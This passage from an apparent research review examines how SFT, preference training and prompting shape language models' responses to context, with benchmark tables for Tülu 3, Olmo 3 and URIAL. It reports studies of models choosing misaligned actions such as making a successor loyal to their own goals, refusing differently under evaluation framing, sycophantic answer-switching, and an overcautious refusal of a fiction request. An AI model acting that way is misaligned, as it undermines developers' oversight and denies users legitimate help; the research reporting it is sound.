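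Given a prompt s, it is easy to find a reward that satisfies the equation. When β is 1, the prompt is a perfect substitute for training on the reward log π₀(y | s, c, x) − log π₀(y | c, x). *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a model to behave without an example as it does with one. Finding a prompt for a given reward is harder. As the theorems of Yu and colleagues imply, a suitable prompt may not exist, and a search may miss one that does.

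Shenfeld and colleagues tested how close a prompted model comes to the optimum, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a benchmark in which the model must choose the correct software tool call. The model solved 42 percent of the tasks unaided and 100 percent when its prompt included an expert's response to the task. The prompted model diverged from the original by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the expert responses. Context can therefore produce a large, targeted change in behaviour. But each prompt contained a correct response to its own task, so the experiment does not show that one reusable prompt could do the same. The model had also already been post-trained.

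### Rewards that ignore the context

Whether preference training helps or harms adaptation depends largely on how the reward varies with context. For example, the system prompt for paediatric nurses asks for drug doses and no advice to see a doctor. Let A be the default answer, which recommends a doctor, and B the answer with the dose. Suppose the starting model follows the system prompt fairly well, giving B nine times as often as A, and that this ratio is reversed in ordinary conversations.

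Under the nurses' prompt, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of B. A reward that ignores the context and multiplies A's odds by 100 changes them to 9 to 100, which gives B a probability of about 8 percent. If a reward of the same size instead favours B under the nurses' prompt, the odds become 900 to 1, and B's probability is about 99.9 percent. The last column of the table assumes that one conversation in twenty uses the nurses' prompt.

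| Reward | Right answer in ordinary conversations (A) | Right answer under the nurses' prompt (B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always favours A | 99.9% | 8% | 95% |
| Favours A or B according to context | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The reward that doesn't depend on the context raises the average score but nearly destroys performance for the nurses. A benchmark of mostly ordinary conversations would show this as an improvement.

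In this example the model is as sensitive to context after training as it was before, since the odds of B are still 81 times higher under the nurses' prompt than in ordinary conversations. Training has changed the starting point, which is the constant b in the equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted. The context now needs to supply 100 times as much evidence to restore the old odds, which takes between four and five extra cues if each one triples the odds. Real training can do more damage. Dierking and colleagues found that models trained towards one side of a value question also became worse at recognising which answer expressed the other side.

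A standard reward model receives the whole prompt, so it can take context into account. It will learn to do so only if its training data contain enough cases in which a change of context reverses the preference. Relevant context may also be missing from the input, such as whether the rater is a nurse. Korbak and colleagues cite a 72 percent agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters. When raters disagree for reasons missing from the input, the reward model has to fit one score to all of them.

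### Reward models that take example preferences as input

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the missing information into the reward model's input. The model takes up to 16 examples of someone's choices between pairs of responses, along with the prompt and the response to be scored. It returns a score and a measure of how much evidence it has. Changing the examples changes the scores without retraining.

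During training, a penalty pulls the predicted preference towards 50 percent, and this penalty weakens as the number of examples, N, grows. At one of the settings Hong and colleagues tried, the ideal prediction for the preferred response is (N+1)/(N+2), which is 67 percent after one example and 94 percent after 16. The same formula gives the best estimate of the chance that a coin of unknown bias will land heads after N heads in a row.

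Accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 60.5 to 70.8 percent with more examples. Hong and colleagues mixed examples of opposing preferences on moral dilemmas in various proportions, and the model's choices followed those proportions more closely than did the choices of a language model acting as judge.

These results show that a reward model can adapt, but to train an assistant that adapts, the language model must also receive the relevant information in its input. If the reward depends on examples of a nurse's preferences but the assistant's input never mentions nurses, the assistant can do no better than give the answer with the highest average reward across everyone who might be asking. Hong and colleagues did use their reward model for reinforcement learning, but on mathematics, where it beat a conventional reward model, and beat an exact answer checker by more than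 2.5 percentage points. A test on changes of audience or role would be more relevant here.

### What changed between SFT and preference training

The mathematics does not settle what preference stages do in practice. Two model families from the Allen Institute for AI provide some of the best evidence, because their developers released checkpoints between the stages. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at three sizes with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ettinger and colleagues measured the same stages for Olmo 3.

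The table gives scores after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, in that order. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response obeys constraints such as "exactly three paragraphs". AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judge prefers a response to one from a reference model. The safety score is an average over several tests, and higher is better. It may not be comparable between the two families.

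| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 |

DPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 8.3 points in the smallest Tülu model, but by only 0.5 and 2.6 points in the larger ones, and it lowered the score in Olmo 3. The 8.3-point gain may be due as much to the data as to the method, because the preference stage drew on a pool of 65,530 prompts with constraints of the kind that IFEval tests, and Lambert and colleagues had kept these prompts out of the SFT data. They also wrote a test with 52 constraints that IFEval does not contain. On this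 test, DPO raised the 8B model's score from 17.6 to 23.9 percent and lowered the 70B model's from 26.8 to 26.4 percent.

In Olmo 3, the large gain, 12.3 points, came with reinforcement learning. For instruction following, that stage used programs to check whether responses met the constraints. With such a check, a response is rewarded for having three paragraphs only if the user asked for three, so the reward depends on context even though no one expressed a preference. This suggests that, at least for requirements a program can check, a reward's dependence on context may matter more than whether it comes from human taste.

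**Preferred answers.** DPO raises AlpacaEval scores much more consistently, by 19 to 23 points in the Tülu models and 7 in Olmo 3. This is partly because the models are trained and tested by similar standards. A language model judges AlpacaEval, and a language model also chose between the responses in much of Tülu 3's preference data. Ouyang and colleagues report that human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the SFT baseline about 73 percent of the time. The raters preferred them to those of untuned GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71 percent of the time, but that figure includes the effect of SFT. In both comparisons, most raters came from the group that supplied the model's preference data, though raters from outside the group favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 about as often.

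Ettinger and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the preference objective from that of the data. When they gave the Olmo 3 SFT model further SFT on answers from Qwen 3 32B, its performance fell. When they instead used DPO, pairing Qwen's answers with much weaker ones, performance improved on many tests. The contrast with bad answers apparently taught the model something it could no longer learn by imitating good ones. Most of these tests covered reasoning, mathematics and code, so the results show that preference training can add to SFT, but not that it makes a model better at adapting to its audience or role.

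The safety scores of all three Tülu models fell by 2.2 to 5.9 points during DPO. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), an outside audit of Olmo 3 7B, found that most of the safety improvement came from SFT. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. In the Instruct branch, which answers directly, the rate was 3.0 percent after SFT and 3.9 percent at the end of training. In the Think branch, which reasons first, it was 8.9 percent after SFT and 7.6 percent at the end. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches.

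Ettinger and colleagues' own safety score for the Think branch rose slightly during DPO, so the direction of the effect there depends on the test and the judge. Latif and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Although these versions had the same starting model, their safety differed greatly depending on what was rewarded. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 10.3 percent with rewards for following precise instructions to 55.7 percent with rewards for general tasks.

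An unsafe rate measures only part of context-appropriate behaviour. A model that refused everything would score zero but be useless to the paediatric nurses. A small rise after DPO could mean that the model has become careless, or more willing to help in general and so sometimes helps the wrong person.

**Diversity.** In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had each Olmo 3 7B checkpoint answer each prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

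| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both branches, so narrower output from a tuned model is not by itself evidence against preference training. DPO's effect depended on what SFT had left. It removed about a tenth of the remaining diversity in the Think branch and more than a third in the Instruct branch. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the SFT data, since the Think data came from only two teacher models. However, the branches are not independent, because Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint. It regained some of the diversity that Think SFT had removed, so its figure of −38 is the net result of both SFT stages.

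Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10 percent of the loss remained on HumanEval, a coding test, but 83 percent remained on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The branch trained with only reinforcement learning kept its diversity but was much less accurate, solving 50 to 61 percent of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for the finished Think model.

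Diversity within one prompt also differs from adaptation between prompts. A model that gave the ten-year-old the same good answer 16 times and the clinician a different good answer 16 times would adapt perfectly but have no diversity on this measure. The losses are more worrying for contested questions, where several perspectives could be appropriate. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes such questions, the Think branch lost 78 percent of its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures cannot show which perspectives disappeared, and they did not test whether asking for a missing perspective would bring it back.

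## Experimental designs that separate adaptation from training

A model's answers to one prompt reveal little about how it would answer another. To find out whether training changed a model's ability to adapt, researchers have to vary both the training and the context and check whether the effect of one depends on the other.

### A two-by-two example

Imagine that researchers ask a base model and its tuned version whether febrile seizures are dangerous, with and without a line stating that the reader is ten years old. They then count the answers that would suit a ten-year-old. These are invented numbers:

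| Model | Without the line | With the line | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 80% | +70 | +3.58 |
| Tuned | 2% | 85% | +83 | +5.63 |
| Tuned minus base | −8 | +5 | +13 | +2.04 |

The odds of an answer with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. In the base model, the line raises the odds from 1/9 to 4, a factor of 36, and log 36 is 3.58. In the tuned model it raises them from 1/49 to 17/3, a factor of 278, and log 278 is 5.63.

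The line has a larger effect in the tuned model on both scales. But only 5 of the 13 extra points come from the tuned model doing better when the reader is a child. The other 8 come from it writing for a child less often when nobody has mentioned one.

The two scales can also disagree. If the tuned model reached only 50 percent with the line, its rise of 48 points would be smaller than the base model's 70, but its odds would have risen by a larger factor, 49 against 36. Percentage points measure how many readers get a different answer. Log-odds are closer to the mechanism, since on the Bayesian account each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to them. In the earlier example of the paediatric nurses, training left the effect of the system prompt unchanged in log-odds but cut it from 80 percentage points to about 8.

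Log-odds are unreliable near 0 and 100 percent. If the 2 percent is one answer out of 50, a second such answer would cut the tuned model's factor from 278 to 136, and having none would make it infinite. Percentage points are subject to ceiling effects, because a model that is already right 95 percent of the time can gain at most five points.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the base and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B. They presented 20 requests as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a standalone request, and collected 840 responses from each model. The base model refused 10.7 percentage points less often under the evaluation framing than under the live one, while the Instruct model refused 4.3 points more often. With only 20 requests, the study is a pilot, and its log-odds test of whether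 training changed the effect of framing on refusals was borderline (p = 0.050, or 0.062 when they resampled the requests).

### What each design isolates

Researchers use six main designs, which answer different questions.

| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same contexts for a base model and its tuned version | Whether post-training as a whole changes the effect of context | Which stage was responsible |
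| Base model prompted to match its tuned version | Whether some input can replace the change in weights | Whether ordinary prompts would work; whether a better prompt exists if this one fails |
| Checkpoints from successive stages | The stage at which behaviour changes | Whether the stage's data or its objective mattered |
| Controlled fine-tuning from one starting model | The effect of the single factor that differs | Whether the result holds for larger models and full training recipes |
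| Contexts that contradict the default | Response to context, as opposed to a default that happens to fit | Whether resistance is a lost ability or an intended safeguard |
| Internal components before and after tuning | Whether tuning builds on machinery already in the base model | Whether that machinery was enough to produce the behaviour |

When researchers prompt a base model to match its tuned version using examples that a tuned model wrote, the prompt carries over some of the results of preference training. Even if the two models have equal average scores, their performance may differ between contexts. For example, one may give better answers to clinicians and worse ones to children.

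Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages can show that a change was attributed to the wrong stage. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an irrelevant cue, such as a user's wrong guess, makes a model abandon a correct answer. Four of the five tuned models did so far more often than their base versions. In OLMo 2, for which intermediate checkpoints were available, the rate rose from 5.3 to 57.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference training. Someone comparing only the base and final models could have attributed this rise to preference training.

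The data and the objective usually change together from one training stage to the next, but controlled fine-tuning separates them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned each of two pretrained models on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, such as responding differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

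In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the post-training data and the objective separately in small transformers. After some failed predictions, the models had to decide whether to pay for access to a richer set of rules. The data changed how likely the models considered the richer rules, and the objective changed how sharp their predictions were, but neither changed their criterion for paying. The nearest equivalent for preference training is Ettinger and colleagues' experiment on the Olmo 3 SFT model, which compared imitating preferred answers with learning from preference pairs.

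It is useful to test a model in contexts that contradict its default behaviour, because the default may suit many other contexts by chance. A model that is always gentle and plain will suit a frightened parent without responding to the fear. However, following the context is not always right. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that most base models accept statements that contradict their knowledge at least as readily as tuned models do. A good experiment therefore needs some contexts that the model should follow and some that it should resist.

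Comparing a model's internals before and after tuning can show whether training created a new mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion already do so in the base model, and that the effect of the ten strongest heads more than doubles after tuning. Gupta and colleagues found only weak traces of most of their cues in base models, but a clear trace of the user's explicit suggestion, which is consistent with the first study. However, a trace in the activations does not show that the base model uses the information.

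### Confounds

Tuned models use chat templates, whose markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's, but many base models have never learned these markers. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when given them. *ContractBench* (2026) reports that every base model scored 0 percent on 33 tasks requiring tool calls, and attributes success on the benchmark to post-training. But a model that could do the tasks would also score zero if it had not learned the format for calling a tool.

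The remedy is to test both models in both formats. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with 120 pairs of models that predicted people's choices in repeated bargaining and other games. They dropped pairs in which either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on the permitted answers. With each model in its own format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. Format therefore affected the size of the advantage but not its direction. The study measured how well models predict what people do, which is a different skill from responding appropriately to them.

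Removing the chat template can hide the effects of training. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked OLMo 2 1B about its inner life in several ways. The finished model referred to itself as an AI in 33.8 percent of its responses with the template and 5.2 percent without it, compared with 1.8 percent for the base model.

**Sampling settings.** Developers often run tuned models at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. For a choice between two tokens, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T. In the invented example, sampling the base model at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1 would change its results from 10 and 80 percent to about 4 and 88 percent. Its rise would then be 84 points, slightly more than the tuned model's 83. Shapira and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly. Post-training can also sharpen a model's output,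 but as *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) points out, sharpening alone would not change the most likely answer.

A judge may score tuned answers higher for their tidy style. This bonus cancels out when measuring how a model's score changes between two contexts, but only if the style suits both equally well. Results can also depend on the judge's criterion. Burnat and Davidson's judge assessed whether a response helped with the harmful task, without seeing the framing. When they switched to a classifier that detects unsafe content, most of the differences between model families disappeared.

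The tuned models in Shapira and colleagues' comparison had typically been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the tuned model in Burnat and Davidson's had also been through reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Neither comparison therefore isolates the effect of preference judgments.

### Contamination by chatbot text

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it has become less safe to credit a base model's abilities to pretraining on human writing. A recent base model may have read many answers from tuned models, so a gentle reply to the ten-year-old could be an imitation of behaviour that another model learned from preference training. A successful prompt would then show that this model did not itself need preference training, but not that the behaviour could have arisen if no model had received it.

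Chatbot text reaches base models in several ways. People post their conversations online and write about them. Developers also add instruction data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists a collection called FLAN in OLMo 2's midtraining, and Olmo 3 has similar data. Tuned models may also select or write the pretraining text, and Gupta and colleagues note that earlier Qwen models did both for Qwen2.5. The 7B Qwen2.5 base model was the outlier in their study. It abandoned correct answers 5,580 times, more often than its tuned version, while the other four base models did so between 11 and 280 times. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether the pretraining data was the cause.

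Šekrst measured contamination by counting phrases. "As an AI language model" does not occur in the Pile, a corpus of 383 billion tokens from before chatbot transcripts were common. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later corpus that approximates OLMo 2's pretraining data, and 2,664 times per billion in the SFT data. Contrary to Šekrst's expectation, OLMo 2 did not pick up the standard denial of feelings during pretraining. The base model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.1 percent after "As an AI language model, I don't have", and SFT raised it to 25 percent.

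The base model could still play a chatbot. It described itself as an AI far more often than Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, did, and 74 percent of these descriptions came when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. Reading about chatbots had apparently taught it to portray one when prompted, but not to act as one by default. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a larger one might learn more from the same few examples.

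*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 LessWrong post, found that three base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests on average. One of them, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half. Its refusals were short and blunt, and many gave inability as the reason, while those of its tuned version were long and moralising. In a later check, Pythia 12B refused 13 percent of requests in a bare user-and-assistant format, and all of them after a line describing a helpful, polite assistant. Many of these refusals also gave incompetence as the reason. Models can therefore learn to refuse without chatbot text, but refusal counts do not show whether they refuse for the right reason.

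### The alignment-pretraining experiments

To measure the effect of training on text about AI, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the AI-related text. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that a blocklist flagged as being about AI or hostile non-human minds, 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and resampled the rest to replace them. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

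The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the article-based questions, but none were based on the textbook questions.

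| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, while the small effect of the bad examples did not. Tuned models such as GPT-5 Mini wrote the synthetic documents, so the best-behaved base model had in a sense learned its behaviour from those models.

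All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, so post-training did not simply preserve the effects of pretraining.

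When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1 percent of base training, the misaligned rate after post-training was 15.2 percent, close to the 13.2 percent they found when they spread the examples throughout. A small amount of text added late can therefore influence a "base" model, so instruction data in midtraining is a serious confound.

The results are strong evidence that what a model has read about AI changes how it responds when told it is an AI. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of context, because the questions did not vary the audience or the task. The questions were also simple choices between two options. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

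### Models from before chatbots

The most direct way to rule out contamination is to use a model whose training text predates chatbots. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Both models are available in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection.

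Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text and models trained on modern text a few Python programs as examples and asked for new ones. The pre-1931 models did far worse, but they solved some problems within 100 attempts. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. One model turned a function that encodes a cipher into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models can therefore adapt in context to an unfamiliar kind of text without having read chatbot output.

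The date filter on talkie's training data let through some later text, including material about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks from the 1940s do not matter for this question, but a recent document with a wrong date would. The tuned version of talkie is less suitable because modern models were used in its training. Its SFT began with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old books, but the preference stage used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and a further round of SFT used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version answered in listicles after reinforcement learning.

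Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, kept their fine-tuning data closer to the period. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, then fine-tuned it on responses that used only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples, so some modern influence remains. But the model has had SFT without preference training or chatbot answers to imitate, a combination that is hard to find in a modern model.

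However, historical models are weak. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, TypewriterLM scores 43 percent and talkie 56 percent, compared with 77 percent for the much smaller Qwen3 4B base model. Some of the gap comes from questions about things unknown when the training texts were written, and some from scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions of old texts reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. If a historical model failed to adapt to its reader, the cause could be poor data or limited ability, so a success would be more informative than a failure.

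Models with more recent cutoffs avoid some of these problems. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including ChronoGPT, a series with one checkpoint for each year from 1999 to 2024. The checkpoints up to 2021 learned from modern English written before ChatGPT. Comparing them with later checkpoints on the same contexts would test whether base models became better at adapting to their readers after chatbot text spread, although the web also changed in other ways during those years.

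## Pretrained models prompted to act as assistants

If pretraining already gives a model what it needs to act as an assistant, a good prompt should make a base model act as one. Researchers have tested this since 2021, usually by placing example conversations before the user's question and comparing the answers with those of a tuned model. The best-known experiments predate 2025 and used models that are now old. Nearly all of them measure general answer quality, and none tests whether a model answers a clinician and a child differently.

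### A long prompt and its distillation

The AI company Anthropic ran the first large test, reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The prompt, about 4,600 words long, consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two members of the team wrote the prompt before they had any test to tune it on. The base models had 13 million to 52 billion parameters and all predated ChatGPT, so they could not have learned to act as assistants from its output.

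The team wrote about 200 pairs of better and worse responses and checked which one each model favoured. With the prompt, the models favoured the better response more often, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones. They also improved on harmlessness, although the prompt contained no example of an assistant refusing a harmful request. On the Bayesian account, the prompt made it more probable that the document was a transcript of a well-meaning assistant, and the model filled in the rest of the assistant's character from what it had learned in pretraining.

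The prompted models also wrote less toxic text, but this comparison was confounded because their input included a request for a non-toxic completion, which the unprompted models did not get.

In a separate test, crowdworkers talked to two models at once and picked the better answers. A prompt with one conversation did nearly as well as the full prompt with 14, winning 47 percent of comparisons at the largest model size. But the crowdworkers barely distinguished the 52-billion-parameter model from one a quarter of its size, so they may also have missed real differences between the prompts.

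The long prompt filled most of the models' context window. To free that space, Askell and colleagues introduced *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one:

1. They put the prompt C in front of ordinary text X, half of it pretraining data and half questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. They recorded the probabilities that the 52-billion-parameter model gave to its 50 likeliest next tokens at each position.
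2. They removed the prompt and fine-tuned a model to give the same probabilities from X alone. The loss is D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)), where p₀ is the original model and p_θ the one in training.

Distillation differs from fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. If the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, the prompted model predicts 64 next, and distillation is meant to preserve that prediction without the prompt. A model fine-tuned on the list assigns higher probability to such lists, but does not predict that a new text will start with 64.

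Crowdworkers chose the distilled model over the prompted one 46 percent of the time, so distilling the prompt into the weights kept most of its effect. A model can therefore act like an assistant without a prompt, even if it was never trained on preference judgments.

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to be enough. They worried that a prompted model would imitate an honest assistant without being honest about itself, for instance by implying that it could book a flight. Their prompting tests did not include a preference-trained model, so the results show that a prompt helps but not how close a prompted model comes to a preference-trained one.

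### Retrieved examples

Two years later, *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) directly compared prompted base models with tuned models. It gave Meta's Llama-2 base models about nine examples per question, chosen automatically from a pool of 9,716 for their similarity to the question. GPT-4 then compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 300 test prompts.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Wins against text-davinci-003 |
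|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, no examples | None | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 13B, random examples | None | 62.9% |
| Guanaco 13B | SFT | 76.9% |
| Llama-2 13B, retrieved examples | None | 78.4% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | SFT and RLHF | 84.1% |
| Llama-2 70B, retrieved examples | None | 88.5% |

Even random examples closed most of the gap. The prompted model's narrow win over Guanaco is weak evidence about SFT, because Guanaco was built on the older Llama 1. Llama-2-chat is a better comparison because it shares a base model with the prompted 13B model, and it still performed better. Its lead over the prompted model was larger when each was compared with ChatGPT, a stronger opponent. Llama-2-chat 13B won or drew 58 percent of those comparisons, and the prompted model won or drew 38 percent.

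The prompted models did not reliably behave like a tuned model, even though a tuned model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote all the example answers. When Han asked for a brutal roast with swearing, the prompted models sometimes declined politely and sometimes insulted the user. Of the five examples that best matched this request, two were refusals and three were ordinary answers, and Han suspects that this mixture caused the inconsistency. An operator who needs the same policy every time could not rely on such a prompt.

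### URIAL

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, replaced retrieval with one fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, which they called URIAL. It starts with a system prompt, adapted from Llama-2-chat's, with instructions to give helpful, honest and safe answers, followed by three example exchanges. In the first, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines but sympathises and suggests other ways to deal with the theft. The other two cover how to question a suspect lawfully and what types of renewable energy there are.

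A comparison of base and tuned models' word choices had suggested to Lin and colleagues that tuning mainly changes style. In the prompt's example answers, they therefore copied habits they had seen in ChatGPT and similar models, such as a friendly greeting, a numbered list with details and a closing summary or offer of more help. The prompt contains only three examples, but their style comes from models that had been through preference training.

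The team assembled 1,000 requests to test the prompt. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. Grades run from 1 to 5, and the averages below include safety.

| Base model | Average: URIAL | Average: tuned | Safety: URIAL | Safety: tuned | Tuned model's training |
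|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.29 | 5.00 | SFT and RLHF |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | 4.92 | 4.75 | SFT |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 4.96 | 5.00 | SFT and RLHF |

With only a simple question-and-answer template, the two Llama models averaged 2.90 and 3.33, with safety scores of 1.57 and 1.50. URIAL therefore raised their scores greatly, above all in safety. With URIAL, the smaller Llama still trailed its tuned version, mostly in safety. On the other five grades it averaged 4.34, against 4.36 for the tuned version. Five more examples, one of them about safety, raised its safety score to 4.97 but lowered every other grade.

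Human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers. They preferred URIAL on Llama-2-70B in 16.5 percent of cases and the tuned version in 8.4 percent, and called the other 75.1 percent ties. The split for Mistral was similar. These results support the claim that the prompted models were about as good as the tuned ones, but they support the claim that the prompted models were better less strongly.

In one of the team's case studies, Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery because the story might cause harm, apparently reacting to the word "murder" and missing that the request was for fiction. The same model's base version, prompted with URIAL, offered ten ideas, but the last six were all variations on the killer being someone the reader had thought of as something else, such as a victim, witness or suspect. GPT-4 still praised "10 unique ideas" and gave full marks for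 helpfulness and depth.

### The same prompt on MT-Bench

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models and on an established benchmark, MT-Bench. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics. Each question has a follow-up that depends on the first answer, and GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10. Each cell in the table gives the base model's score with URIAL, then the tuned model's score.

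| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

The tuned model had the higher average in all nine pairs that Zhao and colleagues tested. The gap between the base and tuned GPT-4 was 1.00 point in the first turn and 3.99 in the second, so the second turn accounts for 80 percent of the total. For Llama-3-70B, it accounts for 73 percent. GPT-4 may also have favoured answers from its own tuned version.

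A base model may score low with URIAL because the prompt suits it badly, even if it has the ability being tested. On humanities questions, the GPT-4 base model scored 5.93 with URIAL, while the far weaker Llama-2-7B scored 8.08 with the same prompt. GPT-4's base model surely knows more about the humanities than Llama-2-7B does, so a poorly suited prompt is the more likely explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples may differ between base models. The 2.49-point gap in GPT-4's average therefore reflects only one prompt, and a better one might reduce it.

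### Sampling settings

Part of URIAL's apparent success comes from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely next token (a temperature of 0) and applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. With similar settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

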